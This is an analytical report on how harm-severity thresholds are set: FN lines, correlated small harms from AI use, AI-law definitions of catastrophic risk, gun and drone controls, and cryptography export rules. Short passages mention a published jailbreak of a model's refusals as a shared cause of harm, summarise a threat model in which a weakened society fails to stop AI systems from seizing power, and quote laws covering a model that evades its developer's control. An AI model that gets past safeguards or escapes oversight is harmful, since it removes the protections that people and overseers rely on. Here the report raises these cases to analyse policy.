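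Evans and Verlander (1997) argue in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that these lines can lead to unreasonable conclusions and are inconsistent. Two invented examples, both using a slope of −1, show how this can happen. A plant whose only possible accident would kill 50 people once in 4,500 years fails, with 0.011 expected deaths a year. Another plant, which lies exactly on the line for every death toll from 1 to 1,000, passes, although its expected deaths are about 0.075 a year and its worst accident would kill twenty times as many people. This happens because the line tests each death toll separately and doesn't add up the expected deaths.

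To illustrate the inconsistency, suppose plant A would have an average of nine accidents in 10,000 years, each killing ten people, and plant B would have eight in 100,000 years, each killing 100. Plant A uses 90% of its allowance and plant B uses 80%, so both pass and B looks better. Now each plant adds an identical storage tank, which would have an average of three accidents in 100,000 years, each killing 100 people. Plant A still passes, at 93% of its allowance, but plant B fails, at 110%. The same addition has reversed their order, although B has fewer expected deaths both before and after.

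Evans and Verlander prefer to minimise expected disutility. This is calculated like expected harm, but it replaces the number of deaths in each outcome with a score for how bad the outcome is. The score can rise faster than the number of deaths, which gives large accidents extra weight without causing the reversals. Their objection is therefore to the line as a method, and it leaves open whether a death in a large accident should count for more than a death in a small one.

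### Should a death in a disaster count for more?

A person who dies alone loses as much as one who dies with a thousand others. A disaster that kills many people at once should therefore count for more than the same number of separate deaths only if it causes more damage of kinds that the death toll doesn't include.

Very large losses can disable the services that limit smaller ones. A city's hospitals might treat a thousand casualties spread over a year but only a fraction of them on one night. Bales (2025) notes in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that Britain's health system had little spare capacity at the peaks of COVID-19. If a disaster also cut off food, power and government, many more people would die from the consequences than in the disaster itself. HSE recognises a milder version of this problem by including harm to the public institutions responsible for protecting people in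 what it calls societal concern.

Some losses are also irreversible. A country can rebuild after losing a town, but humanity can't recover from extinction, which would prevent the lives of everyone who might have come later. Safety usually improves through failure, as when engineers investigate a crash and change the design. Precautions against a disaster that would leave nobody to investigate it have to work the first time.

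These are good reasons to worry about civilisational collapse, but they give little support to a steep line for accidents at a chemical plant. A country that loses 500 people in an explosion still has its hospitals, government and engineers. Even for much larger disasters, it seems clearer to include estimates of the additional deaths and the lost future in the severity than to multiply the direct deaths by an arbitrary factor. A multiplier hides the most important assumption, which is how likely society is to recover.

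It is also not clear that the public wants the multiplier. *Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment* (O'Donnell, 2009) describes a literature review for HSE that found little evidence that people are averse to multiple deaths as such. They care more about accidents that they dread, that suggest further danger, or that seem to be the fault of a company or government. Another report for HSE found that the balance of opinion was against giving large accidents extra weight in the numerical estimates. HSE's sample criterion lines at that time included no such weight.

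O'Donnell also mentions a practical problem he calls "salami slicing". Suppose a planning authority scores an accident by raising the number of deaths to the power 1.5. An accident that could kill 1,000 people in a new housing estate scores about 31,600. If the builder instead submits ten applications, each for a tenth of the estate, and the authority scores them separately, the scores total only 10,000. The risk would appear to be about a third as large, even though the same people would live in the same place.

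Money spent on preventing large accidents can't be spent on preventing small ones. Jonathan Wolff's *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety* describes a proposed system to stop British trains from passing red lights. It would have cost at least £3.6 billion, or nearly £100 million for each passenger's life saved, when the government usually valued preventing a death at about £1 million. About six passengers a year died in railway accidents, compared with about 3,500 people on the roads. After a derailment at Hatfield killed four people, speed restrictions made the trains so unreliable that many passengers drove instead, and one estimate put the additional road deaths in the first month at up to five.

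Wolff doesn't conclude that the spending was irrational, because safety policy may have purposes other than saving lives. People may also want to reduce fear, or to eliminate harms that somebody has culpably caused. He considers the railways' higher value for accidents with several deaths a crude way to express such concerns, and argues that the cause of a danger should be considered alongside its probability and severity. He doesn't decide how much weight these concerns deserve.

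His discussion of malice is relevant to deliberate misuse. He doubts that valuing each life saved at £1 million could justify what governments spend on preventing murder and terrorism. One possible reason for this spending is moral outrage. Another is that nobody can give a reliable probability for what a malicious person, such as an arsonist, will do next. Both reasons support spending more on preventing misuse than on preventing accidents. But they apply to a fraudster as well as to someone who makes a virus, so they don't show that rare large misuse deserves more spending than frequent small misuse with the same expected harm.

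### Small harms that share a cause

The weight given to large losses also affects how we should treat small harms, because many small harms can occur together. Suppose n people each cause an uncertain amount of harm in a year, with variance σ². (Variance measures how far a quantity tends to fall from its average, and its square root is the standard deviation.) If the people act independently, the variance of the total is nσ². If the harm from any two of them has a correlation of ρ, the variance becomes

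nσ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The additional term comes from pairs of people. It grows roughly with the square of n, so even a tiny correlation matters in a large population.

If a million people use an AI system and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one harmful incident in a year, the expected total is 1,000 incidents. If the users are independent, the standard deviation is about 32, so nearly every year has between 900 and 1,100 incidents. If the correlation ρ between any two users is 0.001, the variance rises about 1,001-fold and the standard deviation about 32-fold, to 1,000. Nobody could notice such a small correlation by comparing two users, but it makes the yearly total typically vary by as much as its average.

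A rare shared cause can produce this correlation. In 99 years out of 100, there are about 900 incidents. In the remaining year, someone publishes an easy way around a popular model's refusals, and there are about 11,000. The long-run average is still 1,000. But a government would have an 82% chance of going twenty years without a bad year, and in that time its records would show a steady small harm that seemed well understood.

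Software often gives many harms a shared cause because so many people run the same code. The 2017 WannaCry attack exploited one flaw in Windows on a great many computers, and it cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, according to a figure Bales cites. AI models have the same weakness, since a method that gets past one copy's safeguards will usually work on the others.

Correlation by itself makes bad years worse and good years better, but leaves expected harm unchanged. Expected harm rises if one harm makes another more damaging, a possibility Bales explores. In his "polycrisis" model, AI causes several kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and wider access to weapons. These interact to cause much more harm than they would separately, leading to an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

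Harms interact mostly because some of them weaken a society's ability to deal with the rest. Unemployment and inequality can lead to unrest, which weakens the state. Responding to frequent attacks uses up money and staff. Rich people who can pay for private hospitals and gated communities have less reason to fix the problems everyone else faces. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is wrong. Each of these reduces resilience, so a given cyberattack does more damage.

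Bales then describes several ways this could become an existential catastrophe. A few people, companies or states might gain lasting control using surveillance and autonomous weapons. Competition might lead everyone to hand decisions to AI systems that pursue narrow or badly chosen goals. Or a weakened society might fail to stop AI systems from seizing power when a healthier one would have succeeded.

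He claims only that this is plausible enough to study. He deliberately concentrates on how things could go badly and leaves out most of the benefits of AI that might offset the harms. He also acknowledges that interaction can help, for instance if a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation that prevents other harms. The argument that harms can weaken a society's response is fairly strong, and COVID-19 gives it some support. The claim that a weakened society could lead to a permanent loss of humanity's potential is much more speculative, since many countries have survived wars, epidemics and economic collapse.

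The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a similar danger as accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until one more event causes a collapse. According to Bales, she examines it using systems analysis and a deliberately speculative picture of the world in 2040. Like Bostrom's type-2b vulnerability, accumulative risk does not require any single highly destructive act. If either Kasirzadeh or Bales is right, a regulator who looks only for incidents above a certain size could miss the build-up to a catastrophe.

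### Severity lines in AI law and company policy

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". The law took effect in January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, through a single incident.

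The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that people could find in substantially similar form without an AI model, so applying it requires roughly the same comparison as an uplift study.

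New York's RAISE Act originally set its threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, and its definition of catastrophic risk now matches California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. By mid-November 2026, the state had opened registration for developers, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general had set up a team to enforce the law. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

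The California and New York laws use almost the same number of deaths as HSE, but HSE also sets a limit on how often such an event may happen. The two laws require only that the risk be foreseeable and material. A developer that puts the chance of a 60-death attack at one in a million a year can't tell from the definition whether that risk qualifies.

An attack that kills exactly 50 people and injures nobody falls just below the threshold. A more important gap is in deliberate misuse. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital network, directs it throughout, and causes 60 deaths, the attack seems to fall outside the definition on its plain wording, because the cyberattack provision covers only a model acting without meaningful human oversight. When people direct the misuse themselves, the definition mainly covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

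The words "single incident" exclude most widespread small harms. If scammers use a model to take $200 from each of ten million people, they steal $2 billion in total, but each theft is small. An earlier draft of SB 53 had a higher threshold of 100 people, but it counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. One organised fraud with millions of victims would have fitted that wording more easily. If the final wording were applied to firearms, it would cover practically none of the gun homicides in the United States. Excluding such harms may be acceptable if other laws deal with them, as they do with murder and fraud, but it lets a developer comply fully without assessing them.

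OpenAI's own threshold is much higher than the one in California's law. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack that killed 900 people or a cyberattack that cost $50 billion would fall below that threshold. California's law still requires OpenAI to assess risks of the kinds the law lists if they exceed its lower threshold.

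The terrorism data roughly show how much the choice of line matters. Under a power law with an exponent of 2.4, attacks that kill more than 50 people cause about 53% of deaths from attacks that kill at least ten, and attacks that kill more than 2,000 cause about 12%. Deaths from AI misuse may follow a different distribution, and if its tail is heavier, a larger share of them would fall above either line.

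The European Union's AI Act sets no numerical threshold for severity. It defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale. The harm need not come from a single incident, so a fraud with ten million victims could count. But a harm that older and weaker models can cause equally well, such as fake sexual images, may not be specific to the most capable models, however many victims it has. Without a number, developers and regulators also have to argue over what "significant" means.

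## How firearms and drones are controlled through owners, products and places

American gun law deals mostly with harm that falls below a 50-death threshold. In Pew Research Center's 2024 figures, mass shooting deaths equal about 3% of gun homicides under a broad definition, and about 0.15% if only the FBI's active shooter incidents count. Early figures for 2025 are similar. The Gun Violence Archive counted 407 mass shootings and more than 14,600 gun deaths, excluding suicides, according to Newswav's *Over 40,000 shot in US in 2025, gun violence archive reports*. Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Mass Public Shootings* (2026), which uses a narrower definition, lists 20 attacks that killed 36 people, about one in 400 of the deaths the Archive counted.

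RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) estimates that private owners hold between 265 million and 393 million guns. That works out to one gun homicide a year for every 17,000 to 26,000 guns. Any rule about guns therefore mostly affects people who will never shoot anyone. Lawmakers try to target those who will by checking buyers, marking guns so that police can trace them, and restricting where people may carry them.

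### From the factory to a police trace

A company that makes guns for sale in the United States needs a federal licence. It must put a serial number on the frame or receiver, the part that holds the firing mechanism, and record where each gun goes. Gun shops need a licence too, and their customers must fill in a form. The dealer sends the details to the FBI, which checks its records for anything that bars the customer from owning a gun, such as a conviction for a serious crime.

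The background check normally takes minutes but can take up to three business days. *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws* explains that if the FBI has not finished by then, the sale goes ahead by default. This puts the burden on the government to find a reason to refuse the sale.

In the United States, gun dealers keep the forms that record who bought each gun. Congress has barred the federal government from building a central register of gun owners, so police who find a gun at a crime scene can't look up its owner. They send the serial number to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which contacts the maker, then any wholesaler, then the shop. The shop searches its files for the buyer's name. A successful trace identifies the gun's first retail buyer. That person may have sold the gun years ago, but the name gives detectives somewhere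 to start. If many guns are traced to one shop soon after it sold them, the pattern can expose a dealer who supplies traffickers.

Companies seldom pay damages when a gun used in a crime is traced to them. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 blocks most lawsuits against makers and sellers over crimes that other people commit with their guns. Gunmakers therefore have less reason than most manufacturers to worry about what happens to their products after the sale. One exception covers companies that knowingly break a law on selling or marketing guns. Families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School relied on it when they sued Remington, whose insurers settled for $73 million in 2022. Mexico also sued, accusing American gunmakers of helping dealers who supply its drug cartels, but in June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that Mexico had not plausibly alleged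 this.

### Private sales, thefts and home-made guns

Records can stop showing who has a gun as soon as it leaves the shop. Federal law doesn't require private sellers to run background checks. Twenty-one states and the District of Columbia extend checks to most private handgun sales, but a seller can ignore the rule with little risk if no one else knows about the sale. Thieves get guns without a check. In a "straw purchase", someone with a clean record buys a gun for someone who would fail the check.

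Extending background checks to private gun sales doesn't always increase the number of checks. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* (Degli Esposti, Wiebe and colleagues, 2022) reviews studies which found that checks rose after such laws took effect in Delaware and Oregon, but not in Washington or Colorado. Opponents in Washington held an "I will not comply" rally at the state capitol, and many law enforcement officials in Colorado said they would not enforce the law.

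Home-made guns are missing from the records from the start. Companies used to sell kits with an almost finished frame and no serial number, and many did so without a background check. Police call the finished weapons "ghost guns" because there is no number to trace. Law enforcement agencies reported 1,600 of them in crimes in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021, according to a Supreme Court opinion cited in Roll Call's *Supreme Court upholds federal regulation of ‘ghost guns’* (2025).

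ATF responded in 2022 with a rule that treats kits as guns if a buyer can readily turn them into working weapons. Sellers of these kits need a licence and must run background checks, keep sales records and put serial numbers on the parts, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. The challengers argued that the Gun Control Act of 1968 covers guns, not boxes of parts. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in March 2025. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for seven of the nine justices, concluded that the Act covers at least some kits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025).

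The decision restores a control on companies that sell gun kits that are easy to assemble. Kits that need special tools or extra expertise may still not be covered. Building a gun for oneself also remains legal under federal law, and people can now print some of the parts from computer files, which are much harder to control than shipments of metal parts. Police believe that the gun used to kill the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare in Manhattan came from a 3D printer, according to WHYY's *Supreme Court upholds Biden rule requiring serial numbers and background checks*.

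Even a perfect check on new guns would work slowly, because Americans already own so many guns and a well-kept gun lasts for decades. American production peaked at 14.6 million guns in 2021, according to RAND's *How Gun Policies Affect Gun Industry Outcomes*. That was only about 4% to 6% of the guns already in private hands.

### Licensing the owner first

Australia requires gun buyers to prove that they qualify to own a gun. In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania, and within weeks the federal and state governments reached the National Firearms Agreement. *What Happens When Guns Are Taken Away* (2021) lists its terms. An applicant for a licence must be at least 18, pass a "fit and proper person" test, take a safety course and prove a "genuine reason" for owning a gun, such as membership of a target-shooting club or a landowner's permission to hunt. Each gun needs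 its own permit, with a 28-day wait, and the authorities register every gun.

The agreement also banned several types of gun, including many rapid-firing rifles and shotguns. During a 12-month amnesty, owners handed in about 650,000 of these guns for their market value. This reduced the stock of existing guns, which checks on buyers do not affect.

Some American states have part of this system. Under a permit-to-purchase law, a buyer must get permission from a government agency, often the police, before going to the shop to buy a gun, but usually doesn't have to give a reason for owning one. Researchers have studied these laws intensively because Connecticut introduced one in 1995 and Missouri repealed one in 2007, so they could see what happened after each change.

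### Do permit laws reduce killings?

Most of these studies estimate what would have happened in Connecticut without its law by building a "synthetic" Connecticut. This is a weighted average of states without the law, with the weights chosen so that its gun deaths before 1995 match Connecticut's as closely as possible. If gun deaths in the real and synthetic states move together for years before 1995 and separate afterwards, the gap is an estimate of the law's effect. Something else that happened in Connecticut at the same time could also cause a gap, so researchers check whether deaths not involving guns changed too.

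Two studies of permit laws use other methods. *Evaluating Missouri's Handgun Purchaser Law* (2019) uses a "bracketing" method, which gives a range for the effect to allow for events after the repeal that may have affected Missouri differently from the comparison states. *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* (Siegel, 2024) compares changes within 48 states from 1976 to 2022 with changes in states that had not passed the same law at that time.

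| Law | Method | Change in gun homicide |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut adds permits, data to 2005 | Synthetic control | 40% lower |
| Connecticut adds permits, data to 2017 | Synthetic control | 28% lower |
| Missouri repeals permits, data to 2017 | Synthetic control | 47% higher |
| Missouri repeals permits | Bracketing | 17% to 27% higher |
| Permits for all guns in seven states | Comparison of changes over time | 18.3% lower |

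All of these estimates are in the same direction, but the largest are probably too high. Killings without guns also rose in Missouri after the repeal, by about 18%, which suggests violence was increasing there for other reasons. The bracketing estimate is more believable, at 0.9 to 1.3 extra gun homicides per 100,000 people, or roughly 55 to 80 a year in a state of about six million. Tracing data offer some support for a causal link. After the repeal, a larger share of the guns that police recovered in Missouri had been bought in the state, as one would expect if local criminals could get them more easily.

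Siegel's estimate draws on more states, but its 95% confidence interval ranges from a 1.9% to a 32% fall in gun homicides. The central estimate, an 18.3% fall, would have meant about 2,800 fewer deaths nationwide in 2024, with an interval of about 300 to 4,900. The true gain would be somewhat smaller because seven states already have these laws. Even so, 2,800 is more than five times the number of people killed in mass shootings that year, so a law that reduced only everyday killings could save far more lives than one that stopped every mass shooting.

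Siegel found no clear change in non-gun homicides, which makes it less likely that states with permit laws became less violent overall. But gun homicide was already much lower in those states than elsewhere, and in about half of them its trend just before the law differed somewhat from the rest of the country's. Siegel acknowledges that low or falling homicide may have led states to pass permit laws.

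Laws that only require a check at the point of sale showed no benefit in Siegel's study. The estimate was a 3.7% rise in gun homicide, with an interval from a 5.3% fall to a 13.6% rise, so a modest benefit is still possible. Siegel suggests two reasons why permits might work better. Applicants usually have to appear at a law enforcement agency, which may deter someone buying for a criminal. Permit checks also use state records, which cover lesser offences that bar gun ownership, such as domestic violence misdemeanours, better than the federal database does.

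RAND's review, *The Science of Gun Policy*, draws a more cautious conclusion about permits. The fifth and final scheduled edition, announced in January 2026, assesses 18 types of policy using 207 studies, up from 67 in the first edition, and gives more confidence than before that permit laws may reduce homicides (RAND, 2026). According to We Are The Mighty, it covers research published from 1995 to the end of 2024 and assesses the strength of the evidence as well as the effects that followed each law. These are separate questions, because a law that only a few states have tried can have a large estimated effect based on little evidence.

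The evidence is reasonably firm that permit laws reduce gun homicide at least somewhat, but the size of the effect is uncertain by a factor of several. The evidence for background checks on private sales alone is weaker, and their effect probably depends on enforcement. RAND has also found good evidence for laws that require adults to keep guns away from children. One synthetic-control study found fewer youth gun suicides in only nine of 22 states with such laws, but Degli Esposti and colleagues warn that its data were too sparse to be strong evidence against the laws.

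Laws about carrying guns in public control the place as well as the owner, and their effects are more disputed. One study of 33 states linked looser rules on concealed guns to a 13% to 15% rise in violent crime after ten years, but found no clear rise in homicide. Critics who repeated the analysis found that violent crime fell more often than it rose.

Mass shootings are too rare to provide much evidence about which laws prevent them. If there are 20 attacks a year, chance typically moves the total by four or five, so a law that prevented two a year would be almost impossible to detect within a few years. According to The Trace (2024), RAND's previous edition found limited evidence that licensing may reduce mass shootings, while earlier editions had found nothing conclusive.

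### The dispute over Australia's buyback

Gun deaths in Australia fell after the 1996 gun laws, but they were already falling, and researchers disagree about how much the laws sped up the decline. *Australia's 1996 gun law reforms* reports that the rates of gun homicide, gun suicide and total gun deaths all fell at least twice as fast as before. Other researchers have reached different conclusions, including about which kind of death changed.

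Baker and McPhedran, in *Gun Laws and Sudden Death*, projected pre-1996 trends forward and found that only gun suicide departed from its trend. By contrast, a later study, reviewed by Degli Esposti and colleagues, compared Australia with a weighted mixture of other countries and found that homicide fell but suicide did not. It found no change in traffic deaths, which supports the method because a gun law shouldn't affect them. *The Effect of the Australian National Firearms Agreement* (2018) also found no added benefit for gun suicide, and suicides without guns were falling over the same period.

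These studies disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about what would have happened without the laws. A falling trend can level off or speed up by itself. The buyback and licensing were also introduced together, so even a clear break in 1996 couldn't separate their effects. *A critical Response to “How firearm legislation impacts firearm mortality”* disputes one review's claim that 12 of 13 studies found a benefit, and the mixed results above support that objection. Ramchand and Saunders, in *The Effects of the 1996 National Firearms Agreement in Australia*, judge the evidence strongest for gun suicides, mass shootings and killings of women.

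The most striking change was in mass shootings. Australia had 13 in the 18 years before the reforms and none in the following ten and a half. The earlier rate would have produced about 7.6 in that time, and if the attacks were independent, the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 2,000. This overstates the evidence, because one attack can inspire another and governments tend to act just after an unusually bad period, but chance alone is still a poor explanation.

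The protection was never complete. In December 2025 two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney. Police said the older gunman had a licence and legally owned six guns. A licensing system can only refuse people who look dangerous when they apply or when the authorities review them. In response, the federal government announced another buyback and limits on how many guns one person may own.

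### Registering drones and identifying them in flight

Like guns, drones have millions of owners and ordinary uses, and only a few owners do serious harm with them. But a drone's owner can be kilometres away when it does damage, so regulators also try to identify the aircraft in flight.

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires owners to register drones that weigh 250 grams or more. Lighter ones are exempt if people fly them only for fun. Federal law does not require owners to register ordinary rifles. Recreational drone pilots take a short online safety test, while commercial pilots need a certificate. Both generally have to keep the drone below 400 feet (about 120 metres) and within sight.

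Drones that need registration must also use Remote ID, a radio signal that works somewhat like a number plate. It gives an identification number and the drone's position, height and speed, plus the pilot's position if the equipment is built in. Anyone nearby can receive the signal with a suitable phone, but only the FAA and authorised officials can match the number to a name. The FAA began full enforcement in March 2024. Police can use Remote ID to find the pilot during the flight, whereas a gun trace starts after a crime and may take days.

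Remote ID depends on drones broadcasting accurate information. Someone who builds a drone from parts can leave out the transmitter, just as someone who makes a gun at home can leave off the serial number. Remote ID is therefore most useful against careless pilots, who probably cause most of the trouble near airports. If most legitimate drones broadcast an ID, security staff at a stadium can also focus on the ones that don't.

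The European Union relies more on rules about the product. New drones for ordinary use carry a class label, from C0 for those under 250 grams to C4 for models of up to 25 kilograms. The label determines how close to people a pilot may fly. A light C1 drone may pass over an occasional bystander, but a C2 drone, which can weigh up to 4 kilograms, normally has to stay 30 metres away from people not involved in the flight. Heavier drones must stay 150 metres from residential and commercial areas. C1 to C3 drones must have remote identification and a system that warns the pilot when the drone approaches restricted airspace.

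These classes are a simple way to limit the severity of harm. A falling drone hits harder if it is heavier or faster, so the strictest distance rules apply to the drones that could do the most damage. The limits were designed for accidents and do not stop someone from deliberately hitting a person with a drone, although an attacker who buys a light drone has a less dangerous one.

### No-fly zones and the power to bring a drone down

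For years, the most effective no-fly restriction on consumer drones was software from DJI, the Chinese manufacturer that dominates the market. The software prevented its drones from taking off in or entering airspace around places such as major airports unless the user unlocked the zone. No American law required this. It worked because so many people bought DJI drones that one company's software could limit casual misuse.

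In January 2025 DJI removed the automatic block in the United States, after doing the same in much of Europe. Its app now shows FAA data and warns the pilot, who can dismiss the warning and continue. DJI argued that the change matched the regulators' principle that the operator is responsible for a flight. The block had also hindered people with a legitimate reason to fly, such as rescue teams that had to unlock a zone in an emergency.

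The announcement came days after a small drone tore a hole in the wing of a firefighting plane over Los Angeles, putting the plane out of service while large fires burned. The drone's pilot, who had not meant to hit anything, later pleaded guilty. Blocking the drone's take-off might well have prevented the collision. A determined attacker could have avoided DJI's software by using another drone or altering the program. Removing the block therefore probably increases careless incidents more than it helps the few people planning an attack. Relying on a voluntary safeguard is also risky because the company can withdraw it with an update.

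If nothing blocks a drone from flying near an airport, the airport has to detect it and decide how to respond. In December 2018, reports of drones at London's Gatwick Airport disrupted about 1,000 flights and 140,000 passengers. Police never identified a culprit. Drone sightings closed Copenhagen and Oslo airports for several hours on the same evening in September 2025, and Munich and Brussels had closures that autumn. No one died in these incidents, but a cheap device, or even a mistaken sighting, could shut down a major airport.

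Airports close rather than bring a drone down because bullets and falling wreckage can hurt people on the ground, and a jammer strong enough to cut the drone's radio link may disturb equipment that aircraft need. The law was also an obstacle in the United States. A drone counts as an aircraft there, so a police officer who shot one down could be committing a federal crime. For years Congress exempted only a few federal departments, but in December 2025 it extended the exemption to state and local police who have completed federal training. In Europe each country sets its own rules. The German cabinet approved a bill in October 2025 to let the federal police shoot drones down.

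### Do drones favour attackers?

Fear of drone attacks often rests on the belief that air defences can't stop them. In *Will the Drone Always Get Through?*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) tested that belief for large military drones, defined as those with a maximum take-off weight above 600 kilograms. They used research on radar and air defence to examine whether small size, low speed and low altitude let drones evade modern defences.

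They found that small size helps drones avoid radar much less than people assume. These drones are not especially small. The Turkish Bayraktar TB2 has a wingspan of 12 metres, against 9.5 for an F-16 fighter. Radar detects reflected energy, which depends on an object's shape and angle as well as its size. For a given radar, the detection range varies with the fourth root of the reflected energy, so a drone that reflects a tenth as much is still detectable at 56% of the distance.

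A drone can avoid detection by flying slowly if the radar filters out slow objects, but the radar's operators can change the filter. Flying low also helps, because the curve of the Earth hides the drone from radar on the ground. A drone flying at 100 metres comes over the horizon about 54 kilometres from a radar antenna 10 metres up, and about 430 kilometres from a radar plane at 9,000 metres. Calcara and colleagues conclude that current large drones don't have an offensive advantage against a modern integrated system, which combines many sensors and weapons. They are cautious about the next generation, because stealth and swarms will improve but so will radar and data processing.

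The war in Ukraine partly supports the study's conclusions. TB2s destroyed Russian vehicles in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion, but became much less useful once Russia had organised its air defences. The drones that have since changed the war are mostly too light to be included in the study. Small drones carrying a camera and an explosive charge now cause a large share of casualties at the front. Some are controlled through a fibre-optic cable, so radio jamming doesn't stop them.

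Russia has also used long-range attack drones in huge numbers. In one night in September 2025 it launched about 800 drones and decoys, and Ukraine said it had stopped more than 90% of them. Even at that rate, dozens got through. A drone of this kind costs perhaps $20,000 to $50,000, while one interceptor missile for the American Patriot system costs about $4 million, the price of 80 to 200 drones. Calcara and colleagues deliberately measured whether a drone could get through, not what it cost to stop, so their result is compatible with a war in which defenders shoot down nearly everything and still struggle to afford it. Ukraine has begun to close this cost gap with interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each.

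Civilian targets are less well defended against drones than either army. Airports, power stations and concerts have no integrated air defence, and in most countries their staff are not allowed to shoot at drones. The finding that a modern defence can stop large drones therefore does not apply to them.

### How one drone incident could become a large one

At present, civilian drones mostly cause widespread small harms, such as invading people's privacy, carrying contraband into prisons and delaying flights. A hobby drone can lift only a small load, and one person can usually fly only one at a time. Larger payloads, more autonomy, and software that lets one operator control many aircraft could increase the damage from a single incident.

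Farm and delivery drones already carry tens of kilograms, and a heavier load makes an attack more severe. For an attack meant to kill many people, though, the explosive or other dangerous material may be harder to get than the drone. Governments control much of this material separately, and it is a better point of control than the drone, because batteries, motors and flight controllers are everyday goods.

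Autonomous drones can fly or find a target without constant direction from a human pilot. Defenders can jam the link between a pilot and a drone, but a drone that steers itself by camera may not need that link. Autonomy also makes Remote ID less useful for catching the person responsible, who may have left before the flight begins.

The number of drones used in an attack could matter most. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 drones into Russia in trucks and attacked several air bases at once. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it hit about 20 and destroyed about ten. Even the lower figure is remarkable for such cheap weapons, but a state intelligence service spent about a year and a half preparing the operation, and President Volodymyr Zelensky said each drone had its own pilot.

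A private group that needs 117 pilots to fly 117 drones will find it harder to keep its plot secret than one person working alone. Suppose each member has an independent 2% chance of giving the plot away, a figure invented for illustration. A plot with 117 members would stay secret about 9% of the time, compared with 98% for one person. Software that let one person fly all 117 drones would remove that safeguard. Companies already fly thousands of drones from one computer in light shows, though these follow planned routes in clear airspace where nobody is trying to stop them.

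Another invented case shows the effect on severity. If a defence stops 90% of drones and each one that gets through kills two people, an attack with one drone causes 0.2 deaths on average. An attack with 500 causes 100, which is above California's threshold for a catastrophic AI incident. The number of owners and the type of drone are the same in both attacks. Registration and weight classes would not reflect this increase in severity, because each aircraft could be small, legal and registered until the day of the attack.

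## Why controls on cryptography gave way

Registration and weight limits work on objects that someone has to build, ship and store. American officials spent decades trying to keep strong encryption software from spreading abroad, even though it is only text.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. An eavesdropper who knows the method can still try every possible key, so longer keys are safer. A key of 40 bits (binary digits) has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. Encryption protects card payments, medical records and private conversations. Apart from ransomware, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand money for the key, the harm it does is mostly indirect. A drug dealer whose messages nobody can read is harder to catch, so crime becomes less risky, and a group planning a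 very large attack can hide its preparations.

### From the munitions list to the Clipper chip

Until 1983, every export of an encryption product from the United States needed its own licence from the State Department, which classed such products as munitions. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study for Congress, the controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government see and influence what companies were developing. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually lose some of their ability to eavesdrop.

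Under a 1992 agreement with software publishers, ordinary commercial software could be exported on easier terms if its keys had no more than 40 bits and the numbers it used for exchanging keys had no more than 512 bits. Products for banking could use encryption of any strength. The Council's committee found no technical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise.

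The limit soon looked inadequate. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days. A student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did the same a few months later with one $83,000 graphics computer. That machine could have tried every 40-bit key in 15 days, but it would have needed about 2,700 years to try every 56-bit key.

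Americans could use any encryption they liked within the United States, which made it hard to stop programs from leaving the country. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email with much longer keys. Copies soon appeared abroad, and federal investigators spent about three years looking into whether he had illegally exported a munition. They closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code, the human-readable text of the program, as a book that people overseas could buy and scan.

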